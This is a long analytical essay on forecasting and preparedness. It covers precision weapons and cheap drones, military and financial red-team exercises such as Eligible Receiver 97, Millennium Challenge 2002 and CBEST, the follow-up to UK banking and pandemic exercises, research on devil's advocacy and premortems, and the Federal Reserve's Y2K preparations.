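In the 1980s, Soviet officers wrote that the Americans were combining long-range sensors with precise weapons, and that this threatened Soviet plans for a war in Europe, which relied on superior numbers and successive waves of attackers. Marshall's office took up the argument and looked for earlier cases in which new technology had made old methods of fighting obsolete. Marshall came to call such a change a revolution in military affairs, and this became his best-known idea. In the office's 1992 assessment, Andrew Krepinevich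 argued that long-range precision weapons linked to networks of sensors would come to dominate warfare. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, breaks such a revolution down into four parts: new technology, new military systems built with it, new ways of operating, and new organisations. Marshall insisted that a revolution happens only when armed forces develop the last two.

The 1992 assessment was right about the technology. Fewer than a tenth of the bombs that American aircraft dropped in the 1991 Gulf War were guided, compared with about two-thirds in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which overthrew Saddam Hussein in three weeks. In *Technological Optimism and the Imagined Future*, Regens, Uttley and Vandepeer write that the 2003 campaign confirmed a profound change in the American way of fighting, and that China and Russia learned from it that they needed to modernise.

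After the Gulf War, many officials outside Marshall's office misunderstood his idea, treating precision strike as the one revolution when he had meant it as the latest in a series. Some also expected sensors to remove most of the confusion of battle. The Army's Future Combat Systems, for example, relied on better information to make up for thinner armour. But in Iraq and Afghanistan, the enemy mixed with civilians and used home-made bombs. Langan Riekhof and Lin judge that these bombs, a very old weapon, arguably prolonged the American involvement by years.

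Regens and colleagues think this kind of disappointment is usual. They concluded from warfare since 1914 that new weapons more often disrupt an enemy for a time than transform war, partly because armed forces' equipment, training and habits tie them to older methods. Precision weapons fit this pattern in Iraq, where they brought victory in the invasion but did not decide the outcome of the war.

### Cheap drones

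By the 2020s a soldier in Ukraine could use an airborne camera to find a vehicle and hit it precisely within minutes, much as the theory of linking sensors to precision weapons had implied. But the theory's American readers had imagined satellites, stealth aircraft and million-dollar missiles, which few countries could afford. The sensor in Ukraine was often a consumer quadcopter such as the Mavic, which the Chinese company DJI made for aerial photography. The weapon was often a small racing-style drone that cost several hundred dollars and carried a few pounds of explosive. Its pilot steered it through video goggles. Ukraine made about two million drones in 2024.

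Langan Riekhof and Lin class these drones as a surprise that comes from new uses of existing things, which they consider likelier today than a wholly new technology. The drones gave small units and armed groups without an air force the ability to make precise air attacks, and armies had to rethink their tactics, protection and electronic warfare. The Houthi movement in Yemen used drones to attack ships in the Red Sea, which drew allied navies into defending merchant shipping.

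Anyone could already buy a quadcopter, so it was more useful to ask what an enemy could do with a thousand of them than to ask a panel of scientists what engineers could build in seven years. Islamic State fighters gave an early indication in 2016 and 2017, when they dropped grenades from quadcopters on Iraqi troops in Mosul. The Pentagon set up an office in 2020 to coordinate defences against small drones, but it did not buy many small drones of its own.

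Adaptation in Ukraine was also faster than a normal weapons programme. Each side jammed the other's radio links, so operators changed frequencies. By 2025 both sides were flying large numbers of drones controlled through a thin fibre-optic cable, which could not be jammed. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked bombers parked at Russian air bases with 117 small drones, launched from lorries that had carried them hidden to positions near the bases. One of the bases was more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. In 1955 the Killian panel had worried about a surprise attack on American bombers at their bases, though by aircraft and missiles.

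The 1992 assessment therefore predicted the pattern of fighting better than it predicted the cost. Marshall's warning about organisations held up well. Ukraine created a separate drone branch of its armed forces in 2024, and volunteers and front-line units modified their own equipment without waiting for a formal requirement.

### Who had asked

The American panels that led to prompt action answered a question from an official who could act on the answer. Gardner had asked von Neumann's committee about warheads, and the Air Force acted in three months. Eisenhower had asked Killian's panel about surprise attack, and he approved the U-2 before the panel had written its report. The Gaither panel answered a broader question than Eisenhower had asked, and he took only part of its advice. Marshall had wanted Krepinevich's assessment, but Marshall commanded no forces and bought no weapons, and readers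 elsewhere could interpret it as they liked.

Whether officials asked for a forecast helps to explain whether they acted on it, but asking does not make the forecast accurate. Officials also tend to ask when they already suspect the answer, as Gardner did, so some of the credit for the panels' success may belong to the people who chose them. Langan Riekhof and Lin say that ignored warnings often reach leaders too early, when they are busy with something more immediate, or when the warning does not suit their plans. These problems are less likely when an official has asked for the warning.

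Such officials have backed American attempts to catch up on drones. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline it had delivered hundreds. In July 2025 Hegseth told the services to treat small drones as consumables, like ammunition, and allowed colonels to buy them. But Congress had barred the Pentagon from buying Chinese drones, and China made most of the world's small drones and many of their parts. American manufacturers first had to build factories and find other suppliers, which takes a long time.

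## Red teams and crisis exercises, and what was done with their findings

The expert panels of the 1950s told officials what an enemy might do, whereas a red team is a group assigned to attack a plan, system or assumption as an adversary would. In a crisis exercise, officials respond to an invented emergency to find out whether their plans work and whether they agree on who decides what. Many crisis exercises use a red team to create the emergency. Both methods identify weaknesses, but they improve preparedness only if someone then fixes them.

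### What a red team is given and what it reports

A red team starts with an objective, such as cutting a headquarters off from its units or reaching a bank's payment system. The sponsor decides how much the team knows about its target, what forces or tools it may use, how long it has, and what it must leave alone. A small control group knows both sides' plans, keeps them apart, and can stop the attack if it endangers real work. The defenders, usually called the blue team, may not know that the attack is a test. If they do know, they will probably be more alert than usual, and the test will overstate how well they defend.

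A red team that has to follow a script can reveal only the weaknesses that the scriptwriter suspected. Letting the team choose its own methods may expose a weakness that nobody had thought of, but the team may also win on the first morning and leave everyone else with nothing to practise. The umpires of Fleet Problem IX faced this choice in 1929, when they kept a carrier in play that should have been ruled sunk.

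At the end of an exercise, the red team reports the route it took, the weakness that allowed each step, and what the defenders noticed and when. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one proves much less, because a real enemy might be more capable or more patient. Neither result shows how likely a real attack is.

### Eligible Receiver

By the mid-1990s the American armed forces ran much of their transport, pay, medical and supply work over unclassified computer networks. Officials knew an enemy might attack those networks but had never practised a large-scale response. The Joint Chiefs of Staff did this in an exercise from 9 to 13 June 1997. Their briefing slides, *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, list the State, Justice and Transportation departments, the CIA and the FBI among the participants.

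The red team came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. It played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces trying to make the United States change its policy towards them. In *Eligible Receiver 97*, according to Martelle (2018), the team used ordinary equipment and tools that anyone could find on the internet. The planners simulated an attack on electricity and emergency telephone lines in eight American cities, based on weaknesses they had assessed. The red team carried out a real attack on the Defense Department's computers, in which it got into many systems, changed and removed data, and interrupted e-mail and telephone service. Keith Abernethy, who chose the team's targets, said that the defenders were on the run by the third day and that the team had carried out only about 30% of what it could have.

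The exercise also had a physical side, which became public only in 2018. Role-players hijacked a real ship, and the staff in Washington had to prepare options for dealing with hostage-takers at satellite tracking stations in Guam and Hawaii.

Most of the findings were about organisation. Nobody was responsible for coordinating the defence of the department's networks, and the department had no arrangement for working with the rest of the government, allies or private companies. The defenders had little ability to detect an attack and could rarely tell who was behind one. Major General Byron of the Marine Corps, who wrote up observations on the exercise, noted that it was hard to distinguish a crime from an act of war, and therefore to decide whether the police or the armed forces should respond.

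The organisers passed on the findings quickly. Their closing slides, *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, list dates for presenting the results to the senior commanders on 25 June, a presidential commission on critical infrastructure on 26 June, the individual services on 2 July and the Secretary of Defense on 3 July, less than three weeks after the exercise ended.

They did not fix the weaknesses as quickly. In February 1998 intruders broke into Defense Department computers across the country through a well-known flaw. American forces were preparing for possible operations in the Gulf, and officials feared that the intrusions were part of a coordinated attack. On 26 February the FBI served warrants on two 16-year-olds in California. The Joint Staff concluded that the episode confirmed the exercise's findings from eight months earlier, since the department still had no effective warning system, could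 not detect intrusions well and could not identify the intruders.

In December 1998, eighteen months after the exercise, the department created its first joint command for defending computer networks. Major General John Campbell ran it and reported directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. After several reorganisations, the joint command became part of US Cyber Command, which since 2018 has had the same rank as the command in charge of nuclear weapons.

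Martelle writes that the exercise led directly to the new command. This may give the exercise a little too much credit, because the February intrusions also pushed officials to act, and no one can separate the two effects. Several of the people who have publicised the exercise, including Abernethy and Campbell, were also involved in the events. But the exercise probably made the intrusions harder to dismiss as a teenage prank, since officials had already seen what a more serious attacker could do with similar tools.

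### Millennium Challenge 2002

In July and August 2002 US Joint Forces Command, which developed new ways for the services to fight together, ran an exercise called Millennium Challenge. The command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes it as the largest joint experiment the United States had conducted, with more than 13,500 people at 25 locations. Some of the forces were real and the rest were simulated by computer. The exercise cost about $250 million.

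The scenario was set in 2007. The American side, Blue, was to try out "rapid decisive operations", a method of attacking an enemy's key points so fast and precisely that resistance would collapse. The method relied on operational net assessment, a shared database about the enemy's political, military and economic systems. Despite its name, this was not a long-range comparison of the kind Andrew Marshall's office made.

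Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, led the opposing force, Red, playing a rebellious commander in a country on the Gulf. His report to the organisers, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002), is the fullest account of the exercise from Red's side. The Pentagon kept it secret until 2024. Van Riper explains that he had no access to Blue's information and had to follow events through an invented news channel and his own commanders' briefings.

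Blue was moving a second group of amphibious ships into the Gulf and had sent an ultimatum that expired on 27 July. Van Riper decided that war was certain and struck first, with aircraft, ships and missiles timed to arrive almost together. According to the National Security Archive (2024), Red launched some of its weapons from commercial ships and defeated the American battle group in ten minutes. Press accounts in 2002 put Blue's losses at sixteen ships.

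Blue had some warning. In mid-July its database recorded that Red's aircraft seemed to be training to hit a valuable American ship with many weapons at once. On 26 July Red rehearsed the attack over land with about two-thirds of the aircraft, and Blue did not react.

The control group then had to decide what damage the strike had done. A retired naval officer with thirty years' experience in surface ships assessed the hits and counted major warships and four amphibious ships among the losses. The controllers ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. They later found that the simulation had wrongly prevented Blue's ships from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. When the officer removed every hit by those missiles, his count of losses fell by one cruiser.

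According to Van Riper, the controllers revived only as many ships as Blue needed to carry on. General Peter Pace, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs, publicly defended the decision, arguing that a commander killed on the first day would sit idle for the other thirteen, while reviving him would yield thirteen more days of experiment. Real paratroopers and marines also had fixed landing dates, and Joint Forces Command was using the exercise to test twenty pieces of equipment and procedure unrelated to beating Red.

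Van Riper graded each limit on Red by how much it would distort the results, and he reserved his highest grade for limits imposed after the ships returned. From 29 July the exercise director sent orders directly to Red's chief of staff. Red's air-defence crews had to switch on their radars so that Blue could find and destroy them, and the controllers planned to turn the units off if that failed. When Blue could not gather enough troops to attack four islands, the controllers had the defenders of two surrender. Blue also failed to find the Red commander, who sent his most sensitive orders by courier and avoided the telephones that Blue could intercept. So from 5 August the controllers wrote his location into the script each day, until Blue killed him on 9 August.

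Van Riper and Joint Forces Command largely agree about what happened but disagree about what it meant. In its final report, the command acknowledged that it had gradually restricted Red until the ending was scripted, which ensured a Blue victory and allowed the exercise to move on to the period after the fighting. Van Riper concluded that the organisers could present the exercise only as training, while the command regarded it as a major step in developing its ideas. Reviving the fleet was reasonable if the aim was to give thousands of people practice, as it had been for the admirals of 1929. But the exercise could not show how rapid decisive operations would fare against an enemy free to resist them, because Red no longer had that freedom after 29 July.

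The organisers' analysis plan also counted the experiment as a success if it validated, refined, modified or revised the concept, and did not mention rejecting it.

Van Riper wrote his report as an aggrieved participant who could not see what Blue was doing. He criticised Blue for making almost no attempt to influence Red's population, but the controllers told him afterwards that Blue had produced many messages meant to do so, which never reached his side. He also acknowledged that the simulation might have left Red with more forces than it should have had. Still, the most damaging parts of his account rest on messages he quoted from the controllers.

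In 2008 General James Mattis, then head of Joint Forces Command, ordered it to stop using operational net assessment and the accompanying planning method. By then the war in Iraq had done more to discredit these ideas than Millennium Challenge had. Nate Jones, who requested Van Riper's report in 2013, argues that the exercise foreshadowed the difficulties in Iraq. His argument fits the insurgency, whose fighters also hid among civilians and used simple weapons, better than the invasion, which was about as fast as the concept had promised.

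The red team won within days in both exercises. In Eligible Receiver, the Joint Chiefs were not attached to any plan for defending networks, and the intrusions were real, so no umpire could reverse them. In Millennium Challenge, Joint Forces Command had spent more than two years on its concept and also employed the umpires. Two cases cannot prove that these differences determined how the findings were treated, but that explanation is consistent with the optimism that sponsors of new weapons tend to show.

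### Breaking into banks with permission

Financial regulators have tried to keep the sponsor of an exercise from controlling its result. In 2014 the Bank of England and its fellow regulators introduced CBEST, a programme that tests how well large British financial firms withstand a simulated cyber attack. The tests are "intelligence-led", meaning the testers imitate the attackers most likely to target that firm.

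A specialist company first studies the firm being tested as a criminal gang or a hostile state would, then writes plausible attack scenarios that would seriously harm one of the firm's important services. A second team carries these out against the firm's live systems. Only a few people at the firm know about the test. The testers look for a way in, try to reach important systems, and stop before they cause damage. The firm pays for the test but cannot overrule a finding that the testers broke in. Afterwards it writes a plan to fix the weaknesses they found, and its supervisors see the findings and follow the work.

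The European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks published a similar scheme in 2018, called TIBER-EU, for "threat intelligence-based ethical red teaming". The active attack lasts at least twelve weeks, because patient intruders are harder to notice. Attackers and defenders then review it together step by step. Since January 2025 an EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, has required the most important financial firms to undergo such tests, normally every three years. Results stay with each firm and its supervisors, so there is little public evidence on what TIBER-EU tests find.

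The British regulators publish an annual summary without naming firms. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic*, published in January 2026, covers thirteen tests. The testers got in and moved around by exploiting unpatched or badly configured computers, weak passwords, passwords saved in spreadsheets, and accounts with more access than their owners needed. Some firms had not separated their critical systems from the rest of their networks. At others, the help desk did not check who was calling. The summary lists automation by AI among the techniques of the most capable attackers, but these weaknesses are old and can be exploited without it.

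The previous year's tests had also found gaps in basic defences, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators publish cyber findings for 2024* (2024). These repeated gaps do not prove that firms ignore the findings, because the firms tested differ from year to year and the summaries do not show whether a firm that failed one test did better in the next. Attackers also need only one way in, so they can succeed even against a firm that has fixed most of its weaknesses. The 2025 summary counts 469 successful tactics but gives no number for the unsuccessful ones, so there is no success rate to compare over time.

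The Bank of England says weaknesses recur partly because firms fix the specific problem but not its cause, such as not knowing what equipment they own. It advises firms not to treat a weakness as closed until they have checked that the repair works. The summary also shows that self-assessment can be unreliable. Firms rated their own ability to gather and use intelligence about attackers above their own targets in every category.

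### The bank in the 2004 exercise

British regulators had earlier run an exercise that identified a serious weakness, but they left most of it unfixed until a bank run occurred. The run had nothing to do with new technology, so the case is evidence about exercises as a method, not about technological discontinuities.

In 2004 the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority, which supervised banks, shared responsibility for financial stability. That year they rehearsed what they would do if a major financial institution ran short of cash. The scenario was a sudden upheaval in mortgage markets in which foreign banks withdrew their money, according to *Northern Rock risk revealed in 2004*, a *Financial Times* report (Cohen and Giles, 2009). It centred on HBOS, then Britain's largest mortgage lender, and Northern Rock, a fast-growing mortgage lender that relied heavily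 on borrowing from other financial institutions instead of on savers' deposits. The exercise showed how Northern Rock's troubles could spread to HBOS.

According to the National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009), the participants' report on the exercise noted that officials had not thought through how they would deal with an insolvent bank whose collapse would damage others, or who would be in charge. The exercise had not tested this directly, because its imaginary bank was short of cash but not insolvent. The participants recommended further work.

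The Treasury did not regard the work as a priority while the economy was doing well. The authorities made some progress, but slowly.

| Date | What the authorities did |
|---|---|
| 2004 | Ran the exercise and noted the gap |
| 2005 | Concluded that the law let them only rescue a bank or let it fail like any other company |
| December 2006, March 2007 | Held further exercises and decided to develop a special procedure for failing banks |
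| May 2007 | Agreed to write a consultation paper |
| September 2007 | Faced the run on Northern Rock |
| October 2007 | Published a discussion paper |
| February 2008 | Nationalised Northern Rock under an emergency law |
| February 2009 | Gained permanent powers under a new law |

In September 2007 news broke that Northern Rock had needed an emergency loan from the Bank of England, and customers queued to take their money out, withdrawing £4.6 billion within a few days. The Treasury stopped the queues by guaranteeing deposits. Its financial stability team, a senior civil servant and sixteen officials, could not close the bank in an orderly way, because repaying depositors would have taken up to twelve weeks and gone wrong in about a quarter of cases. They could not nationalise it either, because no law allowed it and nobody had drafted one. When the government nationalised the bank five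 months later, its guarantees had covered up to £51 billion of the bank's liabilities.

Another mortgage bank, Bradford & Bingley, got into trouble in September 2008. The authorities had been watching it and now had the emergency law. On 27 September the regulator ruled that it could no longer take deposits, and by the 29th the Spanish-owned Abbey National had bought its savings accounts and branches. Bradford & Bingley was an easier case because it depended less on market borrowing, but the comparison still suggests that the missing work had made the earlier crisis much worse.

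The Treasury began its project in early 2007 and had a permanent law only two years later. If it had started in 2005, when the authorities agreed that the existing law was inadequate, the powers might have been ready by the time of the run. But the crisis surely hurried Parliament along, and a minister who asked in 2005 for time to pass a law about failing banks would have had trouble explaining the urgency.

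UK Parliament's *Report looks at nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009) quotes the chairman of the Public Accounts Committee as saying that the weakness had been plain since 2004 and that "nothing much was done". The National Audit Office's account, that work was under way but late, is fairer. It recommended that the authorities agree an action plan with target dates after each exercise and check progress against it.

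Cohen and Giles report that officials chose the scenario because they were worried about banks' growing dependence on market funding. The officials concluded that they could not force the lenders to change, because the banks were profitable and growing and it was hard to say that Northern Rock's business was too risky. Spokespeople for the regulators replied that the exercise was meant to find weaknesses in the regulators' own practices rather than to predict which bank would fail.

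This seems a fair defence against the charge that they had foreseen the crash, since using a bank in a scenario is not the same as forecasting its collapse. *Who saw it coming?* (Hindmoor and McConnell, 2014) examined speeches, official reports, newspaper editorials, company accounts and questions in Parliament from the years before the run, and found that few people inside or outside government had recognised the danger. The defence does not excuse leaving the missing procedure unfinished, however, because a procedure for failing banks would have been useful whichever bank failed.

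### Assigned critics and imagined failures

Psychologists have tested smaller versions of these methods in experiments, where comparison groups are easy to arrange. In devil's advocacy, one person or group criticises a proposed plan without having to offer a better one. In a typical experiment, students read a business case and recommend a strategy. Some receive an expert's advice with a critique of its assumptions, and others receive the advice alone. Schwenk combined the available experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis and found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than unchallenged expert advice. The evidence was inconclusive for dialectical inquiry, in which a second group builds a complete counter-plan from opposite assumptions.

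Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry with groups that worked towards agreement. The groups that argued made better recommendations, but their members were less satisfied and less willing to work together again. Sponsors of a real exercise may react the same way, since they must keep working with the people who embarrassed them.

People seem to respond differently to a critic who sincerely disagrees. In 2001 Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared groups in which one member really disagreed with groups in which one member was told to argue the same position. The others in the group either did not know what this devil's advocate really thought, knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, or knew that the advocate did not. The real dissenter prompted more original thoughts and better solutions than any of the three kinds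 of advocate, including the one who believed the assigned argument. In a related experiment published the same year, Nemeth and other colleagues found that a devil's advocate could even prompt people to think of more support for the view they already held.

This suggests recruiting red-team members who doubt the plan. Van Riper had long been sceptical of claims that technology could take the confusion out of war, and he planned accordingly. But sponsors can more easily dismiss a real doubter as someone with a grudge. The experiments also studied only arguments among strangers that lasted about an hour, and sincerity may matter less when a red team demonstrates a weakness directly. In 1997 the red team did not need to convince network defenders that it was sincere, because it had already broken into their computers.

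The psychologist Gary Klein popularized the premortem, in which a team about to adopt a plan imagines that the plan has already failed, and each member writes down reasons why. This makes it acceptable to voice doubts that would otherwise seem disloyal.

Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) asked people to explain events presented as either certain or merely possible, some set in the past and others in the future. People gave more reasons for the certain events, and described more specific incidents that could have led to them. Whether the event was past or future made no difference. Advocates often cite these experiments to say that imagining an outcome as certain improves people's ability to identify its causes by 30%. But the 30% refers to the number of reasons people gave, and the experimenters did not check whether those reasons were correct, so it does not show that people predict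 better.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the premortem in 2010. They gave 178 people a plan for dealing with an H1N1 influenza epidemic and had them evaluate it with a premortem or another method, such as listing its advantages and disadvantages. The premortem lowered people's confidence in the plan more than the other methods did. This is useful if planners tend to be overconfident, as the planning fallacy suggests. But the result does not show that the revised plans were better, and a premortem could also lower confidence in a sound plan.

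### Whether exercises improve the response

The best test of an exercise would be to compare organisations that had held it with organisations that had not, in the same emergency, but such comparisons are rare. *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (Skryabina et al., 2017) reviewed the research on exercises in hospitals and public health agencies, and found that participants generally gained knowledge and confidence and that exercises were good at exposing gaps in plans. Most of the studies relied on what participants said soon afterwards, and few tracked how they performed in a real emergency. Their confidence is weak evidence, since Blue's commanders in 2002 also believed that their methods were working. Even when an agency that has rehearsed more responds better, the reason may be that it has more money and staff.

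Pandemic exercises help little when the follow-up stalls, as Britain's experience shows. In October 2016 about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated the worst weeks of an influenza pandemic over three days. The organisers concluded that the country's preparations would not cope with a severe pandemic and made 22 recommendations. By June 2020, months into the Covid-19 pandemic, the government had completed only eight. In its first report, published in July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that officials had moved staff from pandemic work to preparing for a possible no-deal exit from the European Union.

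Cygnus also had a gap in its design, because it assumed an influenza virus that had already spread widely. Players had to care for the sick and manage the dead, but did not have to ask whether they could have stopped the spread. The Inquiry judged that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The manoeuvres before 1914 and the banking exercise of 2004 also each left out the condition that later mattered most. Exercise Alice had come closer in February 2016. It simulated an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus, and its participants asked for contact-tracing and quarantine plans, which were not ready in 2020.

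Some of the work after Cygnus proved valuable. Officials had drafted an emergency law for an influenza pandemic, and the government adapted it when Covid-19 arrived. Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act within a week in March 2020. The Treasury had no such draft in 2007, and the difference in speed suggests that an exercise helps most when it produces something finished, even if the details turn out to be wrong.

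The Inquiry recommended that the British governments hold a joint pandemic exercise at least every three years, and publish its findings within three months and an action plan within six. It also asked them to bring in red teams from outside the civil service to challenge official advice. Fifteen years earlier, the National Audit Office had asked the Treasury, the Bank of England and the financial regulator for action plans with dates.

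## Replacing vulnerable systems in advance: the year 2000 and quantum computers

Banks and governments preparing for the year 2000 had a fixed deadline, because many computers would misread the date on 1 January 2000 unless their owners repaired or replaced them first. Banks and governments now have a similar job to do on their encryption, because a large enough quantum computer could break much of it, but nobody knows when anyone will build one.

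### The two-digit year

In the 1960s data often came on 80-column punched cards, and computer storage was expensive, so programmers left out the century and wrote 1965 as 65. Most did not expect their programs to last until 2000. Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, reportedly told Congress in 1998 that he was "one of the culprits", having written such programs himself.

Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, explains how storing years as two digits causes errors. A program that calculates age by subtracting the birth year from the current year gives a person born in 1935 an age of 99 − 35 = 64 in 1999, but 00 − 35 = −35 in 2000. Programs that sort records by date or check whether a bank card has expired make the same kind of error. Some failed years before 2000 because they processed future dates. In the late 1980s, according to one story, the stock system at the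 British retailer Marks & Spencer rejected tinned meat that would expire in 2000, treating it as nearly ninety years old.

Engineers had three main remedies. They could expand every year to four digits, which was the cleanest solution but meant changing programs, files and every connected system together. They could keep two digits and add a rule, called a window, that read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. This was cheaper, but it would fail once dates passed the end of the window, and two systems with different windows would place some years in different centuries. They could also replace the system, but many companies that did so added new features, ran late and cut testing short.

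In 1996 experts estimated that repairs cost one or two dollars per line of code and expected the cost to pass four dollars by 1998, as programmers became scarce. Instead it fell to a few cents, because software companies developed tools that found and corrected the dates automatically.

### The Federal Reserve's programme

The Federal Reserve had to do more than repair its own computers, because it also runs payment systems, supervises banks and supplies the country with cash. It began in late 1995 with its own code. According to *Learning from Experience*, a speech by one of its governors (Kelley, 2000), staff examined about 90 million lines in thousands of programs and had to repair about a tenth. The Federal Reserve estimated the cost of its project at $125 million, but warned that no organisation really knew what it was spending, because most of the people involved were already on the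 payroll.

A repaired program can still fail if another institution sends it dates in an unexpected format. In June 1998 the Fed opened a facility where banks could test their connections to its services. Roger Ferguson, the Fed governor who chaired the international council of financial regulators on the year 2000 problem, reported in *Year 2000* (1999) that more than 9,000 institutions had done so by September 1999, including all the Fed's major customers. The securities industry set its clocks forward, processed hundreds of thousands of mock trades, and found date errors in fewer than one in a thousand. Thirty-four payment systems in nineteen countries ran similar tests with more than 500 institutions.

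Examiners also checked the banks, and the Fed completed a first review by mid-1998. By September 1999, more than 99% of the country's roughly 22,000 insured banks, savings institutions and credit unions had shown supervisors that they had finished preparing and had tested their most important systems.

The remaining danger was that customers would withdraw their money anyway. The Fed ordered an extra $50 billion of banknotes, according to ATM Marketplace's *Fed offers banks Y2K loans* (2002), and stored cash at many sites around the country to get it to banks quickly.

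### Two backstops

By the spring of 1999 the Fed worried less about computer failures than about the precautions people were taking against them. Peter Fisher, the senior New York Fed official responsible for its dealings in the markets, describes in *Money Market and the Century Date Change* (1999) how many banks and securities dealers planned to trade and lend as little as possible around the new year. Each was being prudent, but if they all withdrew, even a small shock could disrupt the market, and firms that relied on borrowing overnight might find no lender. On 30 June, when six-month loans first ran past the end of the year, their interest rate jumped.

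The Fed set up two backstops in advance, for use only if normal arrangements failed. One of them, the Special Liquidity Facility, was open to banks from October 1999 to April 2000. Financially sound banks could borrow against collateral for as long as they liked within that period, at 1.5 percentage points above the Fed's target for overnight interest rates. According to the Yale Program on Financial Stability's *United States: Y2K Special Liquidity Facility*, about 70% of the comments on the proposal asked for a smaller premium. The Fed refused because it wanted banks to make their own arrangements first.

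The Fed also let banks use the new facility without showing that they had tried to borrow elsewhere. Its ordinary emergency loans required this, so other banks took borrowing as a sign of difficulty. Despite the change, banks borrowed little from the new facility, and lending peaked at $1.2 billion on 30 December. In 2003 the Fed changed its ordinary emergency lending along the same lines, charging a higher rate and no longer requiring banks to try elsewhere first.

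Securities dealers could not borrow from the Special Liquidity Facility, so the Fed created the Standby Financing Facility to sell them options on overnight loans. Each option gave a dealer the right to borrow from the Fed on particular days at 1.5 percentage points above the target rate. The Fed auctioned the options in three sets, each covering five business days.

Suppose a dealer buys options to borrow $100 million from the Fed, choosing the set that runs from 30 December to 5 January, at a premium of 0.08% a year. Money markets count 360 days to the year, so the five days cost $100 million × 0.0008 × 5/360, or about $1,100. The options let the dealer borrow at 7%, which is 1.5 percentage points above the target rate of 5.5%. If lenders panic on 30 December and demand 12%, borrowing for one night costs $33,300 in the market and $19,400 from the Fed. The dealer saves $13,900, or $12,800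 after the premium. If the market stays calm, the dealer borrows at about 5.5%, lets the options expire and loses the $1,100 premium. An option used for one night pays for itself if the market rate is above 7.4%.

The Fed had expected to sell about $200 billion of options. It sold $481 billion in seven auctions, according to the Yale Program on Financial Stability's *United States: Y2K Standby Financing Facility*, and collected $6 million in premiums. No dealer exercised any of them. Fisher had called the options "flood insurance" and said the Fed wanted all of them to expire worthless. The Fed still took a risk, because if dealers had used every option for the turn of the year, it would have lent $223 billion overnight, in a system where banks normally kept $10 billion to $15 billion in their accounts with it.

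The options seem to have calmed the market. The extra interest that traders expected lenders to charge over the new year fell sharply after the second auction, in late October, and many dealers told the New York Fed that the programme had eased their worries. The economists Suresh Sundaresan and Zhenyu Wang later found that it had helped to reduce the premium investors paid for easily traded government bonds. But the options were not the only cause, because the Fed had also started to accept mortgage securities as collateral and had made $37 billion of longer loans that ran past the new year. *The Federal Reserve's contingency financing plan for the century date change* (2000), a New York Fed article, attributes the options to fear of a general retreat from trading. By that standard they succeeded, even though they were not used.

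### Was the effort excessive?

Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people have argued ever since about whether the repairs prevented failures or the danger had been exaggerated. The United States spent about $100 billion, which the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged necessary in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). Estimates of worldwide spending range from $300 billion to $500 billion but rest on weak evidence.

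In *The Y2K scare* (2004), John Quiggin, an Australian economist who had written sceptical newspaper columns before the event, argues that most of the money was wasted. He thinks organisations should have made sure that a few critical systems would work and repaired the rest if they broke, a strategy called "fix on failure". The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of the failures would come during 1999, as programs began to process dates in 2000. No critical system was reported to have failed that year, so Quiggin infers that there was little reason to expect disaster in 2000. This inference is weaker than it looks, because many organisations had repaired their critical systems by then, which partly explains the lack of failures in 1999.

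Quiggin's other main evidence is that countries which did much less also had little trouble. Italy's official committee on the problem did not meet until February 1999, but the country still spent about $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States and $38 in Venezuela, according to figures Thomas takes from the International Y2K Cooperation Center. The number of telephone lines is a rough measure of how much technology a country had.

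Late starters could also use other people's repairs. Many used standard software, whose makers posted corrections on the internet for anyone to install. Kelley mentions a report that a very small group of technicians had repaired nearly every public and large private system in Jamaica this way in a few months. Multinational companies repaired their foreign plants and pressed local suppliers to do the same. Some organisations turned their clocks back, which only postponed the problem, and others had staff ready to do the work by hand.

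Quiggin replies that Australia could have waited for other people's repairs too. This is a good argument for a medium-sized country with standard software, and Australia probably missed a real saving. But it doesn't apply well to the United States, which had far more old, custom-made and badly documented programs that nobody else was going to repair. Waiting also depended on other countries starting early enough to develop cheap repair tools.

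Some of the fears were exaggerated. In late 1998 experts predicted that 2% to 3% of the chips embedded in lifts, factories and other equipment would fail, but tests a year later suggested that about one in 100,000 would. The research company IDC estimated that the world had overspent by $70 billion, as Barton reported in the *New Zealand Herald*. It put total spending at $320 billion, so by its figures a little over a fifth was wasted, a much smaller share than Quiggin supposes. The head of New Zealand's readiness commission objected even to that estimate, because IDC had based it on a comparison with countries such as Bulgaria and Vietnam, which depended less on computers.

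"Fix on failure" suits a small shop better than a payment system. After the new year, a date fault in one program in one of the Fed's twelve districts sent millions of dollars to the wrong banks. Staff corrected the fault within two hours and could reverse the payments because it was the only one. Kelley had worried about thousands of faults spreading errors between systems faster than technicians could work. Quiggin exempts critical systems from "fix on failure", so he and Kelley largely agree about the Fed's own computers.

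The strategy also assumes that people will notice the failure. In nine British hospitals, a program that had worked correctly for a decade began miscalculating pregnant women's ages in January 2000 and gave more than 150 of them wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome. Nobody noticed the error until a health visitor in Yorkshire saw that an unusual number of babies were being born with the condition.

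The repairs also carried risks. At the turn of the year, a faulty fix for the year 2000 problem left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours.

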